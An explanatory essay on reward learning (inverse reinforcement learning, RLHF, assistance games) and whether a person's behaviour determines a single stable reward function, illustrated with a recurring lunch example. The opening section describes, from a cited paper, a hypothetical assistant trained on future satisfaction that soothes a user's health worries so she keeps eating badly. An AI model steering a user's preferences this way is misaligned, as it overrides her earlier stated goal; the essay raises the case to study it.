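# Preferences over reward functions and personal identity in reward learning

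## What does reward learning assume about the person it learns from?

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system infers a rule for scoring events from what a person does or says, then acts to score highly by that rule. Engineers use it when they cannot write the rule themselves. It is hard to state in code what makes a table clean or a reply helpful, for example, though most people can recognise both. The method requires assumptions about the person, usually that they have a single scoring rule, that it stays the same, and that they act on it with occasional mistakes. Philosophers of preference and personal identity have long asked whether people are like that, and the question now has practical consequences for anyone who builds these systems.

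*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the trouble with the example of Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant can follow the earlier instruction, which she gave in anticipation of this situation, or defer to what she wants now. In a second version, the developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health turned out to satisfy her more than encouraging good habits did. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly content, though the Alice who made the first request might have been horrified.

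### The decision problem

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process. A state describes the situation at a given moment, and an action is something the agent can do in that state. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the action. "Markov" means that earlier history does not affect those probabilities. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state. A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation, and the agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. Many versions also use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to reduce later rewards, multiplying a reward *t* steps away by γ<sup>t</sup>.

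Suppose that Alice is at any time either well or sluggish, and that at each lunch she eats a salad or a burger. When she is well, a salad is worth 3 to her and leaves her well, while a burger is worth 5 and leaves her sluggish. When she is sluggish, a burger is worth 1 and keeps her that way, and a salad is worth 0 but makes her well by the next lunch. If she starts out well and the lunches go on for ever, her discounted totals are these:

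| Policy | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always salad | 30.0 | 3.75 |
| Burger when well, salad when sluggish | 26.3 | 5.21 |
| Always burger | 14.0 | 5.25 |

A patient Alice eats salad and an impatient Alice eats burgers, even though both assign the same reward to every lunch. To infer what Alice values from what she eats, we therefore have to assume or estimate how patient she is.

### Three ways to learn a reward function

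Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a good policy, usually by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning, as posed in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000), instead extracts a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. The paper begins by characterising every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. If Alice eats salad every day, her reward function is by assumption one that makes daily salad the best policy. A great many reward functions do, and a separate literature addresses the problem of choosing among them.

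Nobody behaves optimally all the time, so later versions allow the person to make errors. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes the usual model, a "noisily expert" human who picks each action with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value (a Boltzmann distribution). On a day when the patient Alice is well, a salad now is worth 30 to her and a burger 29.3, assuming she follows the best policy afterwards. Under this model, she chooses the salad about 67 percent of the time and the burger about 33 percent, and every burger she eats while well counts as an error. The model makes such errors common when little is at stake and rarer as the stakes rise.

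Demonstrations are no use where people cannot demonstrate. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, asked people to compare instead. Contractors read a description of a task, one or two sentences long, and then watched pairs of clips of a simulated robot or a video game, each clip lasting one to two seconds. They could prefer either clip, call the two equally good, or say that they could not compare them. The researchers fitted a reward function to the answers while training a policy to score well by it, and about an hour of such feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot a backflip. The link between reward and answer is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning paired comparisons into scores. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rewards summed over the two clips, then

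$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is *e*²/(*e*² + *e*) ≈ 0.73. Only the difference matters, so totals of 12 and 11 give the same probability, much as a gap in Elo points predicts the result of a chess game at any level of play. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that a person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and means that the person picks the clip with the lower total one time in twenty even when the totals are very far apart. Their formula doesn't discount rewards within a clip, which they note models the person as indifferent to when things happen in it.

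Both of these methods treat the human as a source of data, whereas an assistance game makes the human a player. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, who called the idea cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, define a game between a human and a robot who both receive the human's reward. A robot that watches people who want coffee should therefore come to want them to have it, rather than want coffee for itself. The reward function contains a parameter θ, which is drawn at random at the start of the game and shown only to the human. Everything the human then does is evidence about θ, and the robot has a reason to learn θ because its payoff is the human's actual reward.

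In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human can make two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Let θ be 0.51. A human who ignored the robot would make two paperclips. A robot that began with every value of θ equally likely would conclude only that θ exceeds one half, estimate it at 0.75, and make 90 paperclips, worth 45.9, when 50 of each would have been worth 50. By making one of each item first, the human gives up 0.02 and signals that the mixture is better. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting as one would alone is not, in general, the best way to teach the robot. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) later relaxed the requirement that the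 human be rational, but the human still knows the parameters of the reward function and the robot still has to learn them.

### What developers use on language models in 2026

Judging by published accounts, comparison is the only one of these methods in routine use on language models, where it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the company engaged crowd workers for "preference selection" among other tasks, and the company's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) names two other kinds of reward now used alongside RLHF: verifiable rewards, such as a program checking an answer in mathematics, and rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a second language model marks. *Rufus-Air* (Chang,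 Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes an eight-stage training recipe from Amazon that puts RLHF last, to improve open-ended writing and conversation where no firm check exists.

Inverse reinforcement learning is still at the research stage for language models. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applied it to written reasoning with some success, but describes plain imitation of the demonstrations as the dominant approach. Assistance games are further from use in language models. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) got one to work in the building game Minecraft, where the hidden parameter was the house the player meant to build, and left language models to future work. A few months later, *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) stated that assistance games had "not yet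 been applied to modern LLM agents". It attributed this partly to their assumption that a person's preferences stay fixed through an interaction, and proposed a version without that assumption.

### What the methods take for granted

All three methods assume that there is a reward function to find. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one clip to another whenever the first has the higher total reward. Because any two totals can be compared, preferences that fit this definition cannot be circular, and no two clips can be incomparable. Their contractors did sometimes find clips incomparable, and the researchers left those answers out of the data. The usual justification for assuming a single function is the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, which shows that anyone whose choices among gambles meet a few consistency conditions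 chooses as if maximising the expected value of one function. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert points out that human raters do not fit these conditions well, since even the layout of the options changes what people choose. He also reports a minority view among economists that preferences are prohibitively hard to measure because people have preferences about their own preferences.

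One reply to such doubts came up in the discussion under Rohin Shah's post *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018), which examines the project of learning everything a person cares about as one function. Even if people contradict themselves daily, one could still rank all the courses of action open to them and write down a function that makes the best one optimal. Such a function exists as long as the ranking does. The mathematics is sound, but the reply depends on the ranking, and another participant objected that "best" already presupposes a standard that nobody can state. In Alice's case, one would also have to specify which Alice does the ranking.

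Reward learning also assumes that the person's reward function stays fixed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call θ a set of "static reward parameters", and Carroll and colleagues find the same assumption across existing techniques for aligning AI with people's preferences. Lambert observes that preferences drift constantly, perhaps even during one long labelling session, while the fitting procedure treats each answer as independent of the last. Carroll and colleagues reject the solution of including Alice's mood in the state so that her reward function can stay the same as her mood changes. The enlarged function would have to compare a burger eaten by a carefree Alice with a salad eaten by a worried one, and the earlier and later Alice disagree about that comparison.

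Reward learning also assumes that all the evidence comes from one agent. Suppose Alice chooses salad over burger in fifty comparisons in January and burger over salad in fifty comparisons in June. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to all hundred assigns the two meals equal rewards, even though she was not indifferent in either month. A commenter under Shah's post argued, more radically, that someone given different life experiences would become a different person with different values, so no single reward function would fit observations across possible lives. Shah conceded that if this is right, the problem extends beyond his topic and dooms any scheme in which an AI maximises the true human utility function.

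Finally, the person's mistakes must follow a pattern known in advance, whether perfect optimality, Boltzmann noise or a one-in-ten chance of a random answer. Without such a pattern, a machine could not infer the person's goal from their actions, so it could copy them but not pursue their goal better than they do. In a rare direct test, Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in Minecraft over 18 sessions, each from a blueprint on the screen, so that the goal was known exactly. In three minutes, the people finished 25 percent of a house, while two simulated builders that pursued the same kind of goal near-optimally, one of them approximating Boltzmann noise, finished about 80 percent. Models that imitated recorded play predicted people's individual moves far better than the simulated builders did. Five players are a tiny sample, but the assumed pattern of error did not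 fit them even though the experimenters had given them their goal.

These assumptions probably do little harm when the task is a backflip or a Minecraft house, since the goal is narrow and the work is over within hours. They matter more for an assistant that serves someone for years. Whether it treats Alice's fast-food order as a slip or a change of mind depends on the pattern of error its designer assumed before she said anything.

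With language models, "the person" is usually a group of people. The contractors of 2017 were several people judging clips against somebody else's description of a task, and today's crowd workers are many more. Lambert notes that reducing many individual desires to a single function conflicts with reinforcement learning's idea of a reward. The arithmetic is the same as for the two Alices. Suppose 70 out of 100 raters always prefer short answers and 30 always prefer long ones. The fitted model gives short answers a lead of ln(70/30) ≈ 0.85 in reward, just as it would for one person who prefers short answers but picks the long one by mistake three times in ten. A policy that simply maximises this reward writes short answers for everybody. Chang and colleagues built their recipe on public data and commissioned no new human judgements, so their final stage is even further removed from the people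 whose preferences it reflects.

If the person in reward learning is a construction, someone has to decide how to construct them, and Alice's case shows where that gets hard. In January she wants salad, but she also wants to keep wanting salad, and would dread acquiring the outlook she has in June. She seems to have a preference over reward functions themselves. It is unclear whether such a preference makes sense, because a reward function scores events and does not score itself or other reward functions. If it does make sense, Alice in January and Alice in June may each rank their own function highest, and someone then has to decide which self counts, where a self is a person at one time, with the preferences they have then. Both puzzles also assume that Alice is one agent with a reward function, either within January or across the year, and that may be false.

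## Does a person's behaviour determine their reward function?

A person's behaviour does not determine their reward function, for two reasons. First, different reward functions can recommend exactly the same behaviour, so Alice's behaviour would not fully determine hers even if she were perfectly rational. Second, Alice is not perfectly rational, so her actions also depend on her planner, which is whatever in her turns a reward function into actions, mistakes included. An observer sees only the behaviour that the reward function and planner produce together. Researchers understand the first problem well, and it is often harmless. The second is worse, because watching Alice for longer does not help.

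### Reward functions that recommend the same behaviour

If someone doubled every number in Alice's reward function, every policy's total would double and the best policy would stay the best. Any other positive multiplier has the same effect. Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, is a less obvious change that also preserves the best policy. It gives each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, and replaces the reward function *R* with

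$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Each step now adds to Alice's reward the discounted potential of the state she enters and subtracts the potential of the state she leaves. Over any sequence of steps these amounts cancel, because whatever is added when she enters a state is subtracted when she leaves it. Only the subtraction for her starting state remains, and that is the same whatever she does next.

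Take the patient Alice, with γ = 0.9, and give being well a potential of 10 and being sluggish a potential of 0.

| Lunch | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Well, eats salad, stays well | 3 | 3 + 9 − 10 = 2 |
| Well, eats burger, becomes sluggish | 5 | 5 + 0 − 10 = −5 |
| Sluggish, eats burger, stays sluggish | 1 | 1 + 0 − 0 = 1 |
| Sluggish, eats salad, becomes well | 0 | 0 + 9 − 0 = 9 |

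If she starts out well, eating salad every day is now worth 20.0 instead of 30.0, alternating is worth 16.3 instead of 26.3, and eating burgers every day is worth 4.0 instead of 14.0. Every policy loses exactly 10, so the ranking and the gaps stay the same. Yet the two functions read like descriptions of different people, even though their lunches would be identical. One Alice likes burgers most but gives them up for the sake of later lunches. The other finds a burger awful when she is well, and what she likes most is recovering. The equivalence depends on the discount factor in the formula. At γ = 0.2, eating burgers is best under the original function, while eating salad is best under the shaped one.

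Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward function each kind of data would fail to detect, even if the data were unlimited. Their main results are these:

| Kind of data | Changes it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
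| Actions chosen with Boltzmann noise | Potential shaping; moving reward between possible next states while keeping the average the same |
| Comparisons, with Boltzmann noise, of clips of any length | Changes to steps that cannot happen |
| Comparisons, with Boltzmann noise, of whole courses of events | Shaping that gives every starting state the same potential; changes to steps nobody can reach |
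| Choices between gambles over whole courses of events | The same as in the row above, and positive rescaling |

A person who makes mistakes reveals more about their reward function than one who does not. Under Boltzmann noise, mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise, so their frequency shows how large the stakes are. Doubling all of the patient Alice's rewards would raise her share of salads when she is well from 67 to 80 percent, whereas an Alice who never erred would eat salad every day in both cases. Skalse and colleagues warn that this advantage depends heavily on the noise having exactly the assumed form and on the data repeating every comparison many times.

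Most of this ambiguity does not matter if a machine only has to find the best policy in the environment where it learned, because every reward function that fits the data gives the same best policy. Error-free comparisons are an exception because they show the order of outcomes but not how much better one is than another, which is needed to choose between gambles.

A reward function learned in one environment may also fail in another. In Alice's world a salad never makes her sluggish, so none of her choices there constrain the reward for a salad that does. If a new supplier's salads make her ill one time in a hundred, the learned function might give that event any reward. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that a reward function learned from someone's policy is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's transition probabilities differ from the old ones, however slightly.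 Combining several kinds of data helps less than one might hope, because within a single environment most kinds leave similar ambiguities. Skalse and colleagues suggest gathering data from several environments instead.

All of these results assume that the algorithm correctly models how people generate the data. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that human demonstrations are rarely optimal or Boltzmann-distributed. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the standard models of behaviour as wrong in most applications, and cites experiments in which wrong models led to large errors in the inferred reward. This raises the question of what we can infer from behaviour when we don't know the planner.

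### When the planner is unknown

Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, give the observer every advantage. It knows the environment and the person's complete policy, so it can already predict every action and has nothing left to learn by watching. Its task is to split the policy into a planner *p*, which is a function from reward functions to policies, and a reward function *R*, such that *p*(*R*) is the observed policy. Suppose that Alice's whole policy consists of one lunch, at which she picks the salad. All of these pairs fit:

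| Pair | Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for burger | What a machine maximising that reward would order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Picks the higher reward | 1 | 0 | Salad |
| Anti-rational | Picks the lower reward | −1 | 0 | Burger |
| Indifferent | Picks salad whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Either |
| Swayed by company | Orders what her colleagues order | 0 | 1 | Burger |

The rational, anti-rational and indifferent pairs come from Mindermann and Armstrong, who call them degenerate. The Alice who is swayed by company has a kind of bias that people often attribute to one another.

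Their no-free-lunch theorem generalises the table by showing that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that function. The proof takes one line, because the indifferent planner outputs the observed policy whichever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function. Mindermann and Armstrong also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy a machine adopts in this position, some candidate reward function makes its shortfall at least half of the worst possible. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, for example, a machine ordering Alice's lunch can fall short by as much as 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected shortfall to 1, and no strategy can guarantee a smaller one.

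When several explanations fit the evidence equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. In any pair that fits Alice, running the planner on the reward function produces her policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. The degenerate pairs add only a few instructions to the policy, so they are always among the simplest. In the rational pair, for example, the reward function gives 1 to whatever Alice would do and 0 to anything else, and the planner picks the action with the highest reward.

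Given any sensible pair of planner and reward function, one can build another that produces the same behaviour by reversing the sign of every reward and having the planner pursue the opposite of the reward it receives. These two changes add almost nothing to a program's complexity, so we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what Alice wants from its exact opposite.

The argument depends on the choice of programming language, because program length does, and in a contrived language the sensible pair could be the shortest. Mindermann and Armstrong assume a reasonable language, though what counts as reasonable is an old open problem. They also only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to record a great deal about human error, such as why an irrelevant number sways people's bids for chocolate more than their bids for wine. Rohin Shah, introducing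 a post in which Armstrong set out the argument, found the proof suggestive but noted that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to the other ways machine-learning systems penalise complexity. The sign reversal needs the fewest assumptions of any part of the argument, and it seems enough to show that simplicity alone cannot reveal what someone wants.

### Does the machine learn values or define them?

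In an example from Armstrong's post, an agent presses button 0 until somebody outside presses a button X, then presses button 1 until another press of X switches it back. Even someone who knows the agent's entire program can interpret its behaviour in three ways. It may want to press button 0, with X acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with X freeing it from an annoying social obligation. Or it may always do what it wants, with X changing what gives it pleasure. Alice's move from salad in January to burgers in June can be interpreted in the same three ways: something corrupted her, she finally stopped restraining herself, or her tastes changed.

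In *Learning values, or defining them?*, Armstrong concludes that systems which supposedly learn a person's values are to a large extent defining them. He contrasts two questions. The first is whether a teapot is floating somewhere between the orbits of Earth and Mars, which has an answer even if nobody ever finds it. The second is whether Argentina properly beat England at the 1986 World Cup, where Maradona scored with his hand. Everyone already knows that the referee allowed the goal and the rules forbade it, so the answer depends on what one means by winning. Researchers tend to describe their procedures as ways of finding a person's true reward function, as if it were a fact waiting to be discovered, like the teapot's existence. Armstrong thinks that most of them are proposing a definition and should ask whether it is a good one. He allows that a true reward function might exist, but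 considers it misleading to aim at something that nobody has satisfactorily defined.

The theorem does not establish this conclusion by itself. It proves that behaviour is compatible with every reward function, but a question that the evidence cannot settle may still have an answer, as the one about the teapot does. Treating Alice's values like the football match requires the further premise that her policy contains all the relevant facts. Armstrong adopts this premise in his post, claiming that a thorough study of a human, including their brain wiring, yields only their policy. This seems wrong. Two brains could make the same choices in every situation, one by estimating how good each meal would be and the other by following a fixed list of habits. Their policies would be identical but their wiring would differ, and that difference matters to whether the indifferent planner accurately describes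 Alice.

Knowing how Alice's brain is wired would not fully determine her reward function, either. Suppose neuroscientists found a quantity in her brain that is higher for salad than for burgers, and that her choices follow it. They could call the quantity her reward and say that she maximises it, or call its negative her reward and say that she minimises that. We can reasonably reject the second, anti-rational description because part of wanting something is being inclined to go for it, but this argument relies on the meaning of "want" rather than on any new observation. It also doesn't establish whether Alice loves salad or loves burgers but copies her colleagues, since both descriptions fit that meaning.

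Facts about her brain, her history and her regrets might settle which of those two is right, or they might not. Mindermann and Armstrong cite some evidence that such facts leave some questions about a person's values open. People's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions, and participants in a study of choices between gambles sometimes changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. These findings are better evidence of indeterminacy than the theorem is, and they suggest that only some preferences are indeterminate. There is surely a fact about whether Alice wants to be poisoned, and a machine could learn it. But there may be no fact about exactly how much salad matters to her, all things considered, in which case the answer comes from the designer's choice of planner.

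### What has to be added to behaviour

Mindermann and Armstrong observe that people routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and that these judgements often agree, even though their theorem applies to people as much as to machines. People must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, and hope to find a minimal set that would allow the rest to be inferred from data. For instance, assuming that Alice's choices usually serve her better than random ones would exclude the anti-rational pair, and assuming that she would choose differently if her rewards were different would exclude the indifferent one. Even with both assumptions, we could not tell whether she was copying her colleagues.

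What Alice says about her preferences becomes evidence of her reward function once one assumes that she usually knows what she wants and tells the truth about it. If she tells a friend that she would really have liked the burger, for example, most people would conclude that company swayed her. The assumption is needed because talking is just another action in the formal framework, and a planner that produces her lunch choices whatever her rewards are can produce her remarks as well. It is much easier to accept than a full catalogue of her biases, so asking her helps considerably with the practical problem, even though the theorem still applies. However, Mindermann and Armstrong argue that people's assessments of their own rationality vary with their past and with how someone presents the issue.

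A machine could also try to learn the planner and the reward function together. Mindermann and Armstrong describe earlier work by Evans and colleagues that inferred people's preferences along with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. They call a paper then under review, *Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a promising first try at something more general. Its method starts from a noisily rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent. It needs either a planner that is already close to noisy rationality or training examples from which to learn the planner directly. Experimenters can produce such examples by giving people a goal, as with the blueprints in the Minecraft study. The machine then has to assume that people pursue their own goals the same way they pursue an experimenter's.

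### A person who is still learning

People also choose badly because they do not yet know what they like. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who tries a range of film genres before deciding that they enjoy thrillers most. In the paper's model, the viewer has a fixed reward function and discovers it by trial. An observer sees the viewer's choices but not the rewards, and has to estimate the function as it watches. How well it can do this depends on what it may assume about the viewer.

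Suppose the observer may assume only that the viewer is a "no-regret" learner, whose average shortfall against the best choice shrinks to zero over time. The observer can then identify the best genre by always guessing the one the viewer chose last. With rewards between 0 and 1, its total shortfall exceeds the viewer's by at most 1. But it cannot recover the rest of the reward function. A viewer who watches thrillers every evening from the start has no regret if thrillers are worth 1 and everything else 0, or if all genres are worth the same. Because the viewer behaves identically in both cases, no method can estimate the rewards well in both, so in the worst case the total error in the estimated rewards grows in proportion to the number of evenings.

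Suppose instead that the viewer chooses with Boltzmann noise, using reward estimates that converge on the true values. The observer can then infer differences in reward from how often the viewer picks each option, much as the 70–30 split among raters became a lead of 0.85. In the case that Abdel Sadek and colleagues analyse, once the viewer has tried every option, the method's total error grows roughly with the square root of the number of choices made, so the average error per choice shrinks. They offer only conjectures about two other measures of error for such a viewer.

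The observer thus learns a whole reward function only by assuming a specific form of error, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues concede that Boltzmann noise does not capture the limits of human reasoning. They also assume that the viewer is discovering a taste rather than acquiring one, but someone who came to love thrillers by watching them could have exactly the same viewing record.

### Changing people's answers to fit the model

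Designers can also keep the assumed planner and try to make people conform to it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this on people in the United States recruited online. Participants compared pairs of short routes that a delivery van could take across a grid. The van loses 1 point for each move on ordinary road, gains 1 for a coin, gains 50 for reaching its destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep. The researchers knew which reward function the participants were supposed to apply because they had taught everyone the points first.

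The usual model of comparisons scores each clip by its summed rewards. A rival model assumes that people judge a clip by regret, meaning how far the decisions in it fall short of the best ones available. A detour to collect a coin can win on the sum and lose on regret. The researchers tried to push participants towards one model or the other, and counted how many answers the intended model predicted correctly:

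| Intervention | People per group | Sum model: without → with | Regret model: without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing people the sum or the regret of each route | 39 to 43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Training people to work it out themselves | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training them in one game and testing them in another | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

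Slightly rewording the neutral question, "Which path do you prefer?", to ask which path had better immediate outcomes raised agreement with the sum model by about ten points. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect. When the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to random places, neither of two reworded questions significantly improved the fit with its intended model, and one moved people towards the other model. In most conditions, reward functions learned from the altered answers more often produced near-optimal driving. Training people on the sum model in the same game had the opposite effect.

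The groups were small, and the researchers excluded many participants who misunderstood the task or did not pay attention (19 of 49 in the training experiment and 33 of 60 in the rewording experiment). Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also note that the rival models largely coincide when people rate single replies from a language model, so the findings apply mainly to tasks with many steps. Even so, the sum model predicted only about 50 to 60% of the answers from people whom nobody had influenced, and the regret model did better in every experiment that compared the two. If Alice watched two clips, each showing one lunch, and judged them by regret, she would prefer the salad, because a burger leaves her 0.7 worse off in the long run. A designer who assumed the sum model would infer that the salad lunch has the higher reward, although her original reward function gives the burger 5 and the salad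 3.

The study also suggests that the preferences people express depend partly on how they are elicited. Participants trained on the sum model rated how often they agreed with its rule at only 4.2 on average, on a scale where 7 meant always, while those trained on regret averaged 6.3. Many in the first group were apparently answering by a rule they did not fully accept. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that they change how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible in the game, where the experimenters set the points, but nobody sets points for Alice's lunches. If similar training changed her answers, we could not tell from the answers alone whether she had become better at reporting what she wants or had started to want something else.

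## What could it mean to prefer one reward function to another?

Suppose that the settings of Alice's lunch assistant offer two reward functions. $R_1$ consists of the numbers she started with: when she is well, a salad is worth 3 and a burger 5, and when she is sluggish, a salad is worth 0 and a burger 1. $R_2$ gives 1 for any salad and 0 for any burger. If Alice reports that she prefers $R_2$, she could mean any of these:

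- She prefers what the assistant would order if it maximised $R_2$.
- She would rather be someone whose own wants were $R_2$, a person who simply likes salad.
- She judges that $R_2$ describes what she wants more accurately than $R_1$ does.

Alice can hold one of these views without the others. She might set the assistant to $R_2$ because it keeps burgers off her desk, admit that $R_1$ describes her better, and have no wish to lose her taste for burgers.

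### What a ranking needs

A well-defined ranking needs clearly identified objects, a standpoint from which some are better than others, and consistency. The objects are harder to identify than they seem, because a reward function is a rule for assigning numbers, and hardly anyone cares about such a rule for its own sake. Alice ranks something associated with the rule, which may be a machine's behaviour, a way of being, or a description.

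Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* that any sensible account of a morally sensitive choice must include a standard that applies to the available actions or to the states of affairs they bring about. Comparing Alice's settings also requires a standard, because "better" could mean better for her health, better by her tastes in January, or better by her tastes in June.

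Consistency means that the comparisons do not run in a circle. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) gives the example of a population split into thirds. One third ranks three responses in the order 1, 2, 3, another in the order 2, 3, 1, and the last in the order 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of the people then prefer response 1 to 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. No reward model can reproduce those majorities. One person's preferences can form the same circle, for example if Alice compares three reward functions on health, taste and cost, and always prefers the one that wins on two of the three.

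A ranking can be well defined without being complete. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes a procedure that asks a person to compare sample behaviours and discards every weighting of their concerns that conflicts with an answer. It ends with a whole set of weightings that fit. Suppose that Alice's answers show only that health gets between 40 and 70 percent of the weight and pleasure gets the rest, and that three candidate functions would lead to behaviour with these scores:

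| Function | Health | Pleasure | Total if health gets 40% | Total if health gets 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| C | 2 | 9 | 6.2 | 4.1 |

A beats B on every remaining weighting, so Alice ranks A above B. C beats both at one end of the range and loses to both at the other, so her answers do not rank C against either. This partial ranking cannot be circular, because each weighting is consistent. Further questions might narrow the range, but Alice may have no preference to discover between some of the unranked options. A speaker on a Future of Life Institute podcast argued that people have no preferences, even partial ones, about situations they have never considered.

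### Ranking by what a machine would do

Alice's preference about what the assistant orders is the easiest of the three to make precise. Let *F* be a function that scores a whole course of events according to the person who sets up the machine, usually called the designer. One reward function is then better than another if the behaviour it produces gets a higher *F*-score on average. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, introduced this idea to explain how evolution might have shaped the rewards that animals feel, with *F* as reproductive fitness. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, applied it to designers, who choose a machine's internal goals so as to serve their own. In the notation of Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, with *F* for the designer's evaluation, the best reward function is

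$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[F(h) \mid h \sim M\langle G(R)\rangle\right].$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of candidate reward functions, $G(R)$ is the machine with reward function $R$, $M$ is the environment, and $h$ is the history that results when that machine acts in $M$. The expected value gives every candidate a number, so the ranking is consistent and complete whenever those expected values exist.

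It also depends on $G$ and $M$. For example, let $F$ be the undiscounted total of Alice's own scores over ten lunches, starting when she is well. One assistant considers only the present lunch, and another also considers the next. The usual canteen's burgers make her sluggish. A new canteen serves lighter burgers that leave her well, and she still gives a burger 5 when she eats it while well.

| Canteen | Lunches considered | *F* if it maximises $R_1$ | *F* if it maximises $R_2$ | Better function |
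|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | One | 14 | 30 | $R_2$ |
| Usual | Two | 32 | 30 | $R_1$ |
| New | One | 50 | 30 | $R_1$ |

In the usual canteen, the assistant that considers one lunch and maximises $R_1$ orders a burger on the first day, because the burger's reward is 5 and the salad's is 3. Alice is then sluggish, and it orders burgers for the remaining nine days, for a reward of 1 each. The assistant that considers two lunches and maximises $R_1$ orders nine salads and then a burger on the last day, when there is no later lunch to spoil. With $R_2$, either assistant orders ten salads. Alice's evaluation is the same in every row, but which function is better depends on the assistant's foresight and on the canteen. Asking which function she prefers, in this sense, therefore makes sense only once someone has specified a machine and an environment.

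In the top row, $R_1$ does worse even though it contains exactly the numbers that make up *F*. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) studies when a reward function can represent a designer's preferences among the policies of a separate agent. $R_1$ represents Alice's preferences perfectly in this sense, since it ranks every possible sequence of lunches as she does, but a short-sighted assistant cannot find the sequences it ranks highest. For the same reason, reward functions that are equivalent for a perfect planner need not be equivalent for a limited one. The shaped version of Alice's rewards, which gave −5 to a burger eaten while well and 9 to a salad eaten while sluggish, would make the short-sighted assistant order salad every day.

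Singh and colleagues found this effect in a simulated world of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. *F* rose by one for every step on which the agent was not hungry. Drinking did not directly raise *F*, but the agent could not eat while it was thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned values to the four combinations of hunger and thirst, and let agents learn from each for 75,000 steps. The best function gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty but only −0.01 for being hungry and not thirsty, so it penalised thirst even though thirst did not directly affect *F*. The penalty also had to be about the right size, because some functions made relief from thirst so rewarding that the agents did not eat often enough.

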